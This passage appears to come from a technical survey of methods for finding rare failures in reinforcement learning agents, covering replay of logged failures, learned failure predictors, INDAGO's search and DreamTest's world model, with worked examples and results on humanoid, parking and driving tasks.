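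A tester can directly measure how many training failures persist in an agent that fails fairly often. Suppose the tester splits the log into five equal parts by age, picks 50 recorded failures from each part and runs the finished agent once from each, for 250 episodes in all. If 40% of the failures in a part persist, the standard error for that part is about seven percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 40% from a rate close to the agent's ordinary failure rate. The tester can then drop the oldest parts whose failures recur no more often than the agent fails from ordinary configurations.

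The check isn't practical for an agent as reliable as Uesato and colleagues' median humanoid. If only one recorded failure in 10,000 recurs, 250 replays will almost certainly produce no failures, whichever part of training the replays come from.

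## How can training failures predict failures that have not happened yet?

Failure replay ignores every episode the agent passed, and it can only test configurations already in the log. Both limits matter most when the agent is very reliable, because training has by then fixed almost all of the logged failures. Uesato and colleagues' main proposal was to train a failure predictor on both passes and failures. The predictor estimates how likely the agent is to fail on any configuration, including one new to the agent. The tester then runs the agent only on the configurations with the highest estimates.

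### Learning from agents that fail more often

The goal is to learn the finished agent's true probability of failing from configuration x, which Uesato and colleagues write as f*(x) and call the adversarial value function (AVF). In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates how much reward will follow from a given state, but this one gives the probability of failure. Below, f without a star stands for a learned approximation of f*.

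Random runs of the finished agent would produce too few failures to learn f* from. For the middle humanoid, 200,000 runs would contain about two falls, so a network that predicted zero everywhere would be wrong only about twice.

Uesato and colleagues therefore learn from related agents that fail more often, here the earlier versions of the agent in the training log. They call this a continuation approach. In numerical optimisation, a continuation method solves an easy version of a problem first and follows the solution as the problem gets harder.

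The versions of the agent differ in skill, so the network has to distinguish between them. Its input is the configuration x and a pair of numbers θ, which are the training step divided by the total number of steps and the exploration noise divided by the largest noise level. For example, a humanoid episode from halfway through training, with noise of 0.1 out of a maximum of 0.4, has θ = (0.5, 0.25). The label is 1 if the episode ended in failure and 0 otherwise. To predict whether the last version would fail when running without noise, the tester sets θ = (1, 0).

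Training minimises the cross-entropy loss averaged over the logged episodes. If f is the predicted probability of failure, the loss is −ln f for an episode that failed and −ln(1 − f) for one that passed. If 2 out of 100 similar episodes failed, their average loss is lowest at f = 0.02. The network can therefore learn to estimate probabilities even though every label is a zero or a one.

Without θ, the network would average over all versions of the agent. A pose from which only the noisiest humanoids fell would get the same score as a pose from which less noisy ones fell equally often, though only the second is much use for predicting the finished agent's failures. Even with θ, the network has to extrapolate, because the log contains very few failures near θ = (1, 0). Its predictions there depend on the pattern it has learned from weaker versions.

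### Why the order of the scores is enough

A simple case shows when this extrapolation works. Suppose the failure probability splits into two factors,

f*(x, θ) = g(x) h(θ),

where g(x) is the difficulty of the configuration and h(θ) is the weakness of the agent's version. Take a generator that produces three kinds of track, a half-trained car with h = 1 and a finished car with h = 0.001. (The numbers are invented.)

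| Track | Share of tracks | Difficulty g | Half-trained car crashes | Finished car crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hairpin after a long straight | 1% | 0.8 | 80% | 0.08% |
| Other sharp bend | 19% | 0.1 | 10% | 0.01% |
| Gentle bends only | 80% | 0.01 | 1% | 0.001% |
| All tracks | 100% | 0.035 | 3.5% | 0.0035% |

In 10,000 random drives, the half-trained car crashes about 350 times, including 80 crashes in its 100 drives on hairpin tracks. That is plenty of data to learn that hairpins are the most dangerous. The finished car would probably complete the same 10,000 drives without crashing, so its record would not show which tracks are most dangerous.

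A predictor that learned only from the half-trained car would give hairpins a score of 80%. This is a thousand times too high for the finished car, but the search still works because every other track's score is too high by the same factor, so hairpins still rank highest. A tester who runs the finished car only on hairpins needs 1,250 drives on average to see it crash, compared with about 28,600 on random tracks. The error matters only if the tester wants to use the scores as estimates of the failure rate.

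For the same reason, a search needs its highest scores to be right but can miss many failures that score lower. Biagiola and Tonella, who later trained their own predictor on the log, chose among candidate networks by precision, the share of predicted failures that are real. They required a recall of only 10%, so a network could miss nine in ten failures.

The approach loses its advantage when the finished agent fails in different places from the weaker ones. The reward in Uesato and colleagues' driving task grows with speed. Suppose a half-trained car crawls through chicanes (two opposite bends in quick succession) and almost never crashes there, while the finished car takes them fast and crashes in 0.5% of them. Chicanes get a low score because the log contains few crashes there, so the search keeps trying hairpins. It needs 1,250 drives to find a crash, when 200 drives through chicanes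 would have been enough. If training had also made the finished car perfect on hairpins, the search might keep picking them and never find a crash, and random testing would find one sooner.

The tester can't tell from the log which situation they are in, but they can protect themselves by alternating the predictor's picks with random configurations. This takes at most about twice as many episodes as the better of the two methods would take alone.

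Xu and colleagues checked whether the order carries over to the finished agent. They trained a small network on logged configurations and outcomes, without θ, and tested it on other logged configurations, once against the recorded outcomes and once against the finished agent's. They measured its performance by AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen failing configuration a higher score than a randomly chosen passing one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

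| | Recorded outcomes | Finished agent's outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Parking | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Humanoid | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| DonkeyCar | 0.70 | 0.69 |

The network ranks the finished agent's failures about as well as the failures it was trained to predict. Neither ranking is very good, but evidently not because the labels come from earlier versions of the agent. However, the versions in these logs were already about as reliable as the finished agents, so the check covers only a short extrapolation. Uesato and colleagues' humanoid, which learned from thousands of falls and ended up falling once in 110,000 episodes, is a much harder test.

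### A network for the car and a memory for the humanoid

The two tasks need different predictors. For Driving, Uesato and colleagues used an ordinary neural network with four layers of 32 units and fewer than 4,000 adjustable weights. Its inputs are θ and the 12 numbers that define a track, which give the positions and curvatures of a series of waypoints. Training it on the last 150,000 episodes took about five minutes on one graphics processor.

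An ordinary network has difficulty with very rare failures. The most informative falls in the log are the few by humanoids late in training, when they act with almost no noise. But the network stores what it learns in weights that all configurations share, so these few falls barely change the weights among tens of thousands of passes.

For the humanoid, Uesato and colleagues therefore simplified a design called the differentiable neural dictionary, which keeps the logged episodes in memory and looks up similar ones. To score a pose, the model:

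1. converts the pose and θ into a point in a 16-dimensional space, using a one-layer network;
2. finds the 32 logged episodes whose points are nearest;
3. gives each neighbour i a weight w_i = exp(−d²/2), where d is its distance, so that close neighbours count for more;
4. computes the score

(b + sum of the weights of neighbours that failed) / (2b + sum of all the weights).

The network in the first step learns which differences between poses matter. The pseudocount b is also learned, and it has the same effect as adding a few imaginary episodes, half of them failures, to the neighbours.

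Suppose b is 0.1. A pose with 32 passing neighbours, each of weight 0.5, scores 0.1/16.2, or 0.6%. If one of those neighbours is instead a fall with weight 0.9, the score rises to 1.0/16.6, or 6%. A single recorded fall can therefore raise the scores of similar poses about tenfold, even if the log contains thousands of passes for dissimilar poses.

When a pose resembles nothing in the log, all the weights are close to zero and the pseudocount b sets the score at about b/2b, or 50%. Uesato and colleagues included the pseudocount so that the model could represent uncertainty. It also means the search would pick a completely unfamiliar pose ahead of a familiar one that looks safe. That is probably sensible, although it is unlikely to matter often when the test poses come from the same distribution as the training poses.

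The researchers chose settings such as the number of neighbours by how well the models predicted held-out episodes from the log, not by how quickly the search found failures. A real tester would have to do the same, because they would have no set of the finished agent's failures to tune against. This makes the results more credible than if the settings had been tuned on those failures.

### The search

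With a trained predictor, the search is short:

1. Draw n random configurations from the environment's generator.
2. Score all of them with f, with θ set for the agent under test.
3. Run the agent once from the configuration with the highest score.
4. If it fails, stop. Otherwise, go back to the first step and draw n new configurations.

Drawing a new pool each time makes the tester try different configurations, which is useful because f may well be wrong about the configuration it scores highest. If f were exactly f*, running that configuration repeatedly would be faster. Drawing new pools also ensures that every candidate is one the generator really produces.

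Uesato and colleagues set n to 1,000 for Driving and 10,000 for the humanoid, without trying to optimise it. They tested the same five agents per task as in the replay experiments. The table shows the number of episodes to a first failure for the median agent, with the range over all five in brackets.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) |
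| Failure replay | none found | 10,000 (9,000–220,000) |
| Search with the predictor | 5 (3–11) | 33 (19–56) |
| Speed-up over random testing | 198 (65–250) | 3,100 (2,100–3,800) |

(Each speed-up compares two methods on the same agent, so the median speed-up is not quite the ratio of the median costs.)

For each agent, Uesato and colleagues ran 20,000 episodes picked by the predictor and 5 million random ones, then took the inverse of each failure rate as the average number of episodes needed to find a failure. These averages therefore do not depend on a lucky first hit. For the middle humanoid, there were about 600 falls among the picked episodes and 45 among the random ones, so the random figure is less certain, with an error of perhaps 15%.

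Finding one fall per 33 episodes also means that the humanoid stayed on its feet in 97% of the poses that the predictor rated most dangerous out of 10,000. It would take 98 of these poses to have a 95% chance of seeing a fall.

The gain is smaller when measured in time, but still large. The median humanoid search took six minutes, compared with 77 hours for random testing. Training the predictor took another 70 minutes (the appendix gives 50), which made the whole procedure 61 times as fast. The predictor needs to be trained only once per agent, so finding a second failure would take about six more minutes.

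### How large should the pool be?

Uesato and colleagues repeated the experiment with pools ten times smaller and ten times larger. A larger pool always helped.

| Task | Pool size n | Median episodes to a first failure | Fewest possible with this n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 100 | 23 | 10.5 |
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 1.6 |
| Driving | 10,000 | 3 | 1.0 |
| Humanoid | 1,000 | 173 | 110 |
| Humanoid | 10,000 | 33 | 11.5 |
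| Humanoid | 100,000 | 11 | 1.7 |

The last column is calculated from the middle agent's failure rate p. Even a perfect predictor can find a failure only if the pool of n configurations contains one that would make the agent fail, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For the humanoid, a pool of 10,000 poses contains one only 8.7% of the time, so no method of picking from the pool could average fewer than 11.5 episodes to find a failure.

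The humanoid predictor does very well against this limit. With a pool of 1,000 poses, it picked the dangerous pose in roughly 64% of the cases where the pool contained one. This fell to 35% with 10,000 poses and about 15% with 100,000, but the search still improved because larger pools contain a dangerous pose much more often. The comparison is approximate because the medians may come from different agents. It suggests that the pool did much to limit the search at the sizes Uesato and colleagues chose.

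A larger pool takes longer to score, though. Random testing took about 2.5 seconds per humanoid episode, so 33 episodes should take less than a minute and a half of the six-minute search. If scoring took up the rest, scoring each round of 10,000 poses took about eight seconds. A pool of 100,000 would then cut the episodes from 33 to 11 but lengthen the search to about 16 minutes. That isn't worthwhile in a fast simulator, but it would be well worth it on a physical robot, which a person may need to pick up after every fall.

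### Why the predictor beats replay

Both methods use the same training log, but the median humanoid fell after 33 poses chosen by the predictor, compared with about 10,000 replays. This is partly because replay is limited to configurations the agent has trained on, while the predictor could search new poses that resembled the old failures.

That alone doesn't explain a gap of 300. If a recorded failure marks a dangerous region, replaying it should work nearly as well as trying a similar pose. But most recorded failures don't mark dangerous regions.

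The size of the speed-up shows that the humanoid's failures do not factorise. In the factorised example, hairpins are 23 times as dangerous as the average track for both the half-trained car and the finished car, because h cancels out of the ratio. The predictor's picks made the finished humanoid fall 3,100 times as often as random poses did. If its failures factorised, an earlier version that fell from 1% of random poses would have to fall from those picks 3,100% of the time, which is impossible. The log must contain versions at least that weak. Replay went through about 10,000 recorded falls before the median agent fell again, so if it ran each case once, at least one in 28 of the roughly 275,000 training episodes had ended in a fall.

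The falls must therefore be a mixture. Some come from poses that are hard for every version of the humanoid, but many more come from noise or early clumsiness and could have happened from any pose. Suppose, for example, that the humanoid leans far back in one pose out of 10,000, and that during training it falls from 90% of these leaning poses and, more or less at random, from 5% of ordinary ones. A log of 200,000 episodes then contains about 10,000 falls from ordinary poses and 18 from leaning ones. Suppose also that the finished humanoid no longer falls from ordinary poses but still falls from one leaning pose in ten.

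- Random testing takes 100,000 episodes on average to find a fall.
- Replay has to find the 18 useful cases among 10,018. Only about one replay in 5,600 ends in a fall, and there is a 15% chance that the agent passes the whole list.
- The predictor can tell a 90% failure rate from a 5% one. With n = 10,000, the pool contains a leaning pose 63% of the time, and the agent falls in 6.3% of the runs, or about once in 16.

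The search effort in this example follows the same pattern as the measured results, including the one humanoid agent in five on which replay found nothing. The tester needs the passes as well as the falls. The 18 leaning cases make up 0.2% of the falls, so they stand out only when the tester also knows that the humanoid stayed up in 95% of the ordinary poses and in almost none of the leaning ones. The example also shows that the search can work when failure probabilities don't factorise. The failure probability fell to zero for ordinary poses and ninefold for leaning poses, but leaning poses were always the most likely to end in a fall.

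On Driving, replay had fewer than 20 usable crashes per search because the agents had trained on tracks with sharper bends than the test tracks have. The predictor can also learn from crashes on those sharper tracks, because it represents each track as 12 numbers and can score tracks it has never seen. It then picks the test tracks most similar to the ones where agents crashed. This is probably why it needed five episodes to find a failure, while replay found none.

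### Smaller gains elsewhere

A speed-up in the thousands is possible only when failures are very rare. If an agent fails in 6.6% of episodes, like the humanoid of Xu and colleagues, a search can't make it fail more than 15 times as often, because it would then be failing every time. Xu and colleagues used a version of the same search on their three agents. They scored 3,000 random configurations with the small network described above, ran the agent on 50 of the highest-scoring ones, and counted the novel failures, those whose configuration did not match a failure in the log.

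On average, 50 configurations picked by the network produced 2.0 novel failures for parking, 11.6 for the humanoid and 4.2 for DonkeyCar. That is four times as many as random testing found for parking, about three times as many or more for the humanoid, and at least six times as many for DonkeyCar. Choosing 50 configurations from 3,000 can speed up testing by a factor of 60 at most, and the parking and DonkeyCar results are well below that.

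The logs were also much smaller than those of Uesato and colleagues, which held 150,000 and 200,000 episodes. Xu and colleagues' parking log has 5,099 episodes, and the network has to learn what makes a parking layout of 24 numbers difficult from only 132 failures. Biagiola and Tonella also had few failures to learn from after they made the tasks easier, with fewer than 20 in two of their logs. Instead of predicting failure or success, they trained a model to predict how close each episode had come to failing, measured, for example, by how far the car strayed from the centre of the road, so that it could also learn from near misses.

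## How does search turn recorded failures into new ones?

Uesato and colleagues' search picks from the configurations that the generator produces, without changing them. A seeded search instead starts from a configuration in which the agent failed during training, changes it slightly, and keeps the change if the failure predictor gives the new configuration a higher score. After many such changes, the tester may have a configuration that random drawing would almost never produce.

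Biagiola and Tonella built a tool called INDAGO for this search. They reason that if an agent once failed in a situation and now passes, it may be passing only narrowly, so the right change to the situation could make it fail again.

Biagiola and Tonella give the example of a car in the middle of the car park, at (0, 0) with heading 0.0, that has to reach spot 20. Other cars stand in spots 3, 5, 6, 8, 13 and 19, the last of which is next to the target. Suppose the agent failed here during training but has since learned to park next to that car. Replaying the case now produces a pass, so the tester would discard it. If the search changes the heading from 0.0 to 0.5, which is half a turn, the car starts out facing away from its spot and may fail to turn round and park at the correct angle. The new case combines the difficulty from the recorded failure, the neighbouring car, with one the search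 added. This is an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such a change works.

### How INDAGO picks the change

A configuration has many parameters, and the search must find which one to change, such as the heading. INDAGO uses the failure predictor to find it. Because the predictor is a neural network, a program can quickly calculate the gradient for each input, which is how much the output would rise or fall if that input increased slightly. INDAGO picks the parameter with the largest gradient, positive or negative, and moves it in the direction that raises the predicted chance of failure.

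The gradient gives the direction but not the size of the step, which is random and can be as much as a full turn for the heading. A large step may well lower the score, so the search tries several and keeps the best. Biagiola and Tonella's simpler method, hill climbing, works like this:

1. Start from a recorded failure, or from a random configuration if there are no recorded failures to use.
2. Make a number of changed copies, rejecting any change that breaks the environment's validity rules.
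3. Score the copies and the starting configuration with the predictor.
4. Keep the highest-scoring configuration and go back to step 2, until the time runs out.
5. Run the agent on the configuration that is left.

The alternative is a genetic algorithm, which works on a population of configurations. In each round, it carries over the best ones, picks high-scoring pairs as parents, and sometimes swaps part of one parent with the same part of the other. For example, a new parking case might combine one parent's target spot with the other's heading, parked cars and starting position. The algorithm then changes the offspring as in hill climbing and replaces the worst configurations with more recorded failures to keep the population from becoming too uniform.

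The predictor is a small network trained on logged configurations and outcomes. Because failures are rare in the log, Biagiola and Tonella weighted each outcome in inverse proportion to its frequency, so one DonkeyCar failure counts about 40 times as much as one pass.

The predictors were weak. On held-out episodes from the log, only 24% of the parking configurations that the network labelled as failures had really failed, and it caught 17% of all the failures. The figures were 25% and 12% for DonkeyCar, and 62% and 48% for the humanoid. Biagiola and Tonella argue that a search can still work with such predictors, because they only need to indicate which changes to a configuration make failure more likely.

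### What the search gained over sampling

Biagiola and Tonella compared INDAGO with random testing and with Uesato and colleagues' method, which they call sampling. Each method produced 100 configurations per run, with five seconds to find each one for parking and the humanoid and 30 seconds for DonkeyCar. They ran every method ten times, for 210,000 episodes in all. They tested eight versions of INDAGO, which combined either search algorithm with random or gradient-guided changes and started from either random or previously failed configurations.

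The table gives the average number of failures per 100 configurations. The INDAGO rows are for searches that start from recorded failures and make gradient-guided changes. The last two columns measure variety, averaged over the three tasks from Biagiola and Tonella's figures.

| Method | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar | Configuration groups covered | Behaviour groups covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
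| Random testing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 27% | 24% |
| Sampling | 13 | 1 | 5 | 48% | 47% |
| INDAGO, hill climbing | 13 | 3 | 11 | 86% | 82% |
| INDAGO, genetic algorithm | 27 | 4 | 42 | 64% | 66% |

Biagiola and Tonella measured variety by using a clustering algorithm to group all the failing configurations by similarity, then calculating the share of groups in which each method had found at least one failure. They did the same with the agent's behaviour, such as the path of the car or the height of the humanoid over time. In their examples, one humanoid sinks steadily and is down after about 70 steps, while another partly falls, recovers at around step 120 and falls for good at around step 200, and a developer would probably want to see both failures.

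Biagiola and Tonella's main result is that hill climbing found 50% more failures than sampling, and that these failures were 78% more diverse in their configurations and 74% more diverse in the agent's behaviour. The 50% comes from rounded averages of nine and six failures, while the totals in the table, 27 and 19, give 42%. Both methods found 13 failures in parking, so none of the gain comes from there. The genetic algorithm found almost four times as many failures as sampling, but Biagiola and Tonella prefer hill climbing because its failures are more varied.

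In DonkeyCar, the genetic algorithm's 42 failing tracks were spread almost evenly over the configuration groups, but nearly all the crashes fell into the same behaviour group. The car went off different-looking tracks in much the same way.

The diversity percentages are coarse because there can be very few groups. On parking, all of sampling's failures fell in one configuration group, and this counted as exactly 50% coverage, so there must have been only two groups. Hill climbing covered 100%, so it reached both.

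In 12 comparisons between versions of the search that differed only in their starting points, those that began with recorded failures found significantly more failures eight times and never significantly fewer.

On parking, however, replaying the recorded failures unchanged found more failures than searching from them. Replay produced 31 failing configurations, compared with 27 for the genetic algorithm and 13 for hill climbing. If each replay run also covered 100 cases, INDAGO's changes made the recorded configurations less likely to fail on average. This is not very surprising, since about one in four of the failures its predictor flags are real. On DonkeyCar, replay found 13 failures, slightly more than hill climbing and far fewer than the genetic algorithm. On the humanoid, both searches found more than replay.

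Biagiola and Tonella recommend using both replay and search because they find different failures. They grouped the failures from both methods together and measured how far one method dominated each group, on a scale from 50% for an even mix to 100% for a group that only one method reached. The average was 68% when the search used hill climbing and 81% when it used the genetic algorithm, equivalent to mixes of roughly 80–20 and 89–11. Some of this imbalance would occur anyway, because one method often found many more failures than the other. For the humanoid, hill climbing found three failures for every one from replay, so the average would be 62.5% even if every group had that same 3-to-1 mix.

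### Searching without useful old failures

A seeded search depends on the recorded failures being informative, and for some agents they are not. Biagiola and Tonella tested this by training three more agents on easier tasks. They removed the parked cars, narrowed the range of the humanoid's starting poses, and allowed gentler tracks. These agents passed nearly all of their recorded failures, so the researchers started INDAGO's hill climbing from random configurations instead, though the predictor still learned from the log.

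They tried both the usual pass-or-fail predictor and one that estimates how close an episode came to failure. For the humanoid, closeness depends on how near its height came to the limits that count as a fall. For parking, it depends on the length of the episode, since a long episode suggests that the agent had trouble. The table shows the average number of failures per 100 configurations for each search method.

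| Method | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Failure replay | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Hill climbing, pass-or-fail predictor | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Hill climbing, closeness predictor | 3 | 12 | 10 |

The log was therefore useful even though the failures in it had stopped recurring. Near misses seem to have supplied most of the information, since the closeness predictor found three to four times as many failures on two tasks. It was no better on parking, probably because an episode can also be long when the car starts far from its spot. To use near misses, a tester has to know the task well enough to choose a good measure of them.

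The comparison did not include sampling, so the results show that the closeness predictor and hill climbing work well together, but not whether hill climbing was necessary. Using the same predictor to choose the best of many random configurations might have done nearly as well.

### Searching for variety directly

INDAGO's score depends only on the predicted chance of failure, so any variety in its results is a by-product of where each search starts. Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, added variety as a goal of its own. Their tool, INDAGO-Nexus, gives each configuration two scores:

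- the failure predictor's estimate, as in INDAGO;
- its distance from the configurations that the tool has already selected.

A genetic algorithm starts from recorded failures and tries to raise both scores. The scores often conflict, because the configuration most likely to cause a failure may be almost the same as one already selected. The algorithm therefore keeps the Pareto front, the set of configurations that no other configuration beats on both scores at once. When the front stops improving, or after 50 rounds, the tool selects one configuration from it and starts again. Each new search measures distance from every configuration selected so far, which steers it toward different ones.

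Bartlett and colleagues tried two ways of choosing a configuration from the front. They took either the one with the highest predicted chance of failure or the knee point, where the trade-off between the two scores is best.

They compared the knee-point version with INDAGO's genetic algorithm in 50 runs on each of the same three tasks. To count distinct failures, they grouped failing episodes by the agent's behaviour and counted the groups each method reached. INDAGO-Nexus found a median of seven kinds of parking failure per run, compared with five for INDAGO, and 5.5 kinds of DonkeyCar failure, compared with three. Both methods found a median of one kind of humanoid failure.

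On the parking task, INDAGO-Nexus found more varied failures than INDAGO but fewer in total (10 versus 14.5). A developer looking for distinct bugs would accept that tradeoff, but someone who wants many failures to train on might not.

On parking, choosing the knee point led to seven kinds of failure, compared with three or four when the search chose the highest predicted chance of failure. But on DonkeyCar, the knee point did slightly worse in all four comparisons, with a median of 5 to 5.5 kinds instead of 6. The search that used straight-line distance and chose the highest predicted chance of failure also found 50 DonkeyCar failures, compared with about 30 for most knee-point versions. If failures are easy to find, looking for the most likely ones may produce enough variety.

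Bartlett and colleagues also report that INDAGO-Nexus found its first failure sooner than INDAGO, by 18% on parking, 36% on the humanoid and 67% on DonkeyCar. These differences may reflect settings more than the search itself. INDAGO's median time on parking was 150.53, and the middle half of its 50 runs spanned only 0.03. Times would vary much more if each run stopped when it happened to find a failure, so INDAGO probably ran for a fixed period before returning anything. A shorter period might have removed much of the difference.

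INDAGO-Nexus still relied on INDAGO's small network, which later studies tried to replace with a better predictor. Ramai's bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *XGBoost as a Surrogate Model for Testing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), used XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. *Surrogate Reloaded* (Montero González, 2025) used a Bayesian neural network, which also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. Ramai found that XGBoost beat the original network, and Montero González found that the Bayesian network did so on the parking task.

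In May 2026, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella posted a later version of INDAGO-Nexus that compares five kinds of predictor on the same three tasks. According to Xu and colleagues, the best one depended on the task. A tester with a new agent would therefore have to try several, and each would still use only the configuration and the outcome.

### Simulating the episode

The log also records each episode step by step. In DreamTest, Xu and colleagues use these records to train a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next in an environment. Given a new configuration, the model produces a rough imitation of the whole episode, called an imagined episode, and estimates whether the agent fails in it. Neither the simulator nor the real agent runs at this stage.

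The model's state at each step has two parts, a memory of the episode so far and a randomly drawn part that lets the same configuration lead to different episodes. An imagined episode for DonkeyCar goes like this:

1. One network turns the track into a starting state.
2. Another network predicts the agent's next action, such as a steering command.
3. The model calculates the next state from the previous state, the action and the track. It receives the track again at every step, so that information about a bend is available when the car gets there.
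4. From the new state, the model estimates the chance that the episode ends at this step, and makes a prediction of failure for the case in which it does.
5. The process repeats from step 2 until the episode has almost certainly ended or reaches the time limit.

Xu and colleagues trained all of these parts on the logged observations, actions, rewards and outcomes. They used the pass or fail label only at the last step of each episode, since a crash at step 200 doesn't mean the car was already failing at step 10. They also trained the model to predict several steps ahead without the logged observations, because it has none when it scores a new configuration.

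The score combines two predictions at each step. Let d_t be the estimated chance that the episode ends at step t if it gets that far, and y_t the failure prediction at that step. The chance that the episode is still running after step t − 1 is

S_(t−1) = (1 − d_1)(1 − d_2) … (1 − d_(t−1)),

and the score of one imagined episode is the sum over all steps of

S_(t−1) × d_t × y_t.

Each failure prediction is therefore weighted by the probability that the episode ends at that step. Any remaining probability is assigned to the final step. In this invented example, the imagined episode stops after three steps.

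| Step | Chance of ending if it gets this far (d) | Chance of ending at this step | Failure prediction (y) | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.405 |
| 3 | last step | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.18 |

The score is 0.605. Using the highest failure prediction instead would give 0.9, even though the episode has less than a 50% chance of ending at that step. Using the last prediction would give 0.4. DreamTest averages the scores of several imagined episodes for each configuration.

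### Does the imagined episode help?

Xu and colleagues used AUPRC to measure how well each version of the model ranked logged configurations. AUPRC is roughly the ranking's precision averaged over every possible cut-off. Random guessing would score about the same as the failure rate, which was 0.026 for parking, 0.07 for the humanoid and 0.115 for DonkeyCar.

| Version of the model | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
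|---|---|---|---|
| Full DreamTest | 0.156 | 0.210 | 0.393 |
| No imagined episode | 0.121 | 0.205 | 0.177 |
| Half-length imagined episode | 0.126 | 0.115 | 0.293 |
| Highest failure prediction as the score | 0.039 | 0.191 | 0.217 |
| One imagined episode instead of several | 0.121 | 0.187 | 0.283 |

The "no imagined episode" version learned from the same step-by-step data but predicted the outcome directly from the configuration. It did less than half as well on DonkeyCar, so simulating the drive matters there. On the humanoid, it did about as well as the full model, probably because the starting pose largely determines whether the humanoid falls. Whether a car leaves the road depends more on what the agent does on the way to the bend.

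The imitation is somewhat inexact. The predicted actions explain 82% of the variation in the real ones for parking, 79% for the humanoid and 64% for DonkeyCar, where the agent steers by camera images. The imagined car sometimes continues past the point where the real car would have crashed. This lowers a dangerous track's score but does not necessarily change its rank.

DreamTest ranks configurations clearly better than INDAGO's network does. Measured against the finished agent's outcomes, its AUROC is 0.82, 0.80 and 0.83 on the three tasks, compared with 0.68, 0.71 and 0.69 for the network. DreamTest also had the highest average AUPRC on five sets of configurations chosen to be unlike the log, such as parking spots that were never targets in it and the most winding fifth of a set of tracks. On the unfamiliar parking spots, though, its lead over the closest rival was small (0.067 to 0.058)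 and not statistically significant.

### Fifty simulator runs per method

A better ranking should lead to more failures, but the search method also matters. Xu and colleagues paired DreamTest and five other predictors with three search methods: ranking a random pool, a genetic algorithm, and hill climbing. The other five were INDAGO's two predictors and three older curve-fitting methods. Hill climbing needs gradients, so it ran only with DreamTest and INDAGO's network.

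Each method proposed 50 configurations, and the researchers ran the finished agent once on each. They repeated everything ten times and counted only novel failures. They also built a ten-model version of each predictor, which averages the ten models' scores. The table shows the average number of novel failures for methods that use these ten-model predictors and for methods that don't.

| Method | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
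|---|---|---|---|
| DreamTest, ranking | 6.6 | **21.5** | **12.2** |
| DreamTest, genetic algorithm | 10.1 | 21.4 | 3.8 |
| DreamTest, hill climbing | **14.5** | 19.9 | 4.7 |
| Best rival predictor, with its best search | 11.2 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| INDAGO-Nexus | 5.7 | not run | not run |
| MDPFuzz (fuzzing), two versions | 0.5 and 0.7 | at most 4.0 | at most 0.7 |
| Random testing | 0.5 | at most 4.0 | at most 0.7 |
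| Failure replay | 0 | 0 | 0 |

DreamTest's best combination found 29% more novel failures than the best competing method on parking, 22% more on the humanoid and 79% more on DonkeyCar. The differences were statistically significant on parking (p = 0.019) and DonkeyCar (p = 0.005), but not on the humanoid (p = 0.10).

These percentages compare each predictor's best search on each task, but a tester would not know beforehand which search is best. DreamTest with ranking finds 6.6 parking failures, fewer than the 11.2 that INDAGO's older network finds with the genetic algorithm. DreamTest with hill climbing does best on parking but finds 4.7 failures on DonkeyCar, fewer than the best rival's 6.8. When every predictor used ranking, DreamTest led on all three tasks, by 6.6 failures to 2.7, 21.5 to 14.5 and 12.2 to 6.8.

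Part of the difference between the searches comes from how many configurations they examine. The ranking method scores one pool of 3,000, while the genetic algorithm and hill climbing can score up to 5,000 for each of the 50 proposals. The extra scoring requires no simulator runs, and it probably helps most on parking, where failures are rarest.

Averaging ten models also helped a good deal. With its best searches, a single DreamTest model found 10.2, 12.7 and 7.7 novel failures, compared with 5.4, 11.7 and 6.3 for the best single rival models. On the humanoid, the second figure in each set, one DreamTest model was barely better than one of the older curve-fitting models, which is much simpler to train. (Xu and colleagues' text gives 10.8 for the best humanoid rival, but their detailed results include one with 11.7.)

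MDPFuzz, which mutates configurations and runs the agent on every candidate, did no better than random testing on the parking task. Fifty runs are probably too few for a method that starts with no information from training. The comparison therefore favours methods that learned from thousands of logged episodes, though training produces those episodes anyway.

### Why repeats must not count

Replaying configurations already logged as failures finds no new failures, by definition. If a search seeded with those failures returns the same ones, it also finds nothing new, despite the extra work of training a predictor and running the search.

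The search can easily return a recorded failure instead of a new one. Hill climbing includes its starting configuration among the candidates, so it returns the old failure unchanged if no alteration scores higher. The genetic algorithm carries its best configurations over from one round to the next, so a recorded failure can survive. The predictor was also trained on these failures, so it may score them higher than anything new.

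With the genetic algorithm on DonkeyCar, DreamTest found an average of 36.8 failures in 50 runs, but 33.0 of them were exact repeats of recorded failures. If repeats were counted, this would look like the best result on DonkeyCar by far, three times the 12.2 failures that DreamTest found with ranking. The 3.8 novel failures were almost all alike, falling into an average of 1.1 behaviour groups per run, compared with 4.8 for ranking.

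The number of repeats suggests that the search explored little beyond the recorded failures. About 62% of this car's recorded failures persist, so replaying 50 of them would produce about 31 failures. To get 33, the genetic algorithm must have proposed recorded failures nearly every time.

Xu and colleagues suggest that DreamTest was too accurate for this search because it identified the dangerous region around a recorded track so precisely that the algorithm kept searching there. Errors in the scores of less accurate predictors may have moved the search elsewhere. The same algorithm found 6.7 novel failures with one of INDAGO's predictors.

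A tester can avoid repeating runs by checking each proposal against the log first. This check is easy to add, but it doesn't catch near copies. Xu and colleagues treat two configurations as the same if all their values match to four decimal places, so turning a parked car by 0.0001 of a full rotation, or about 0.04 degrees, makes its configuration count as new. On the humanoid, where all 47 values are continuous, a tiny change to one joint is enough.

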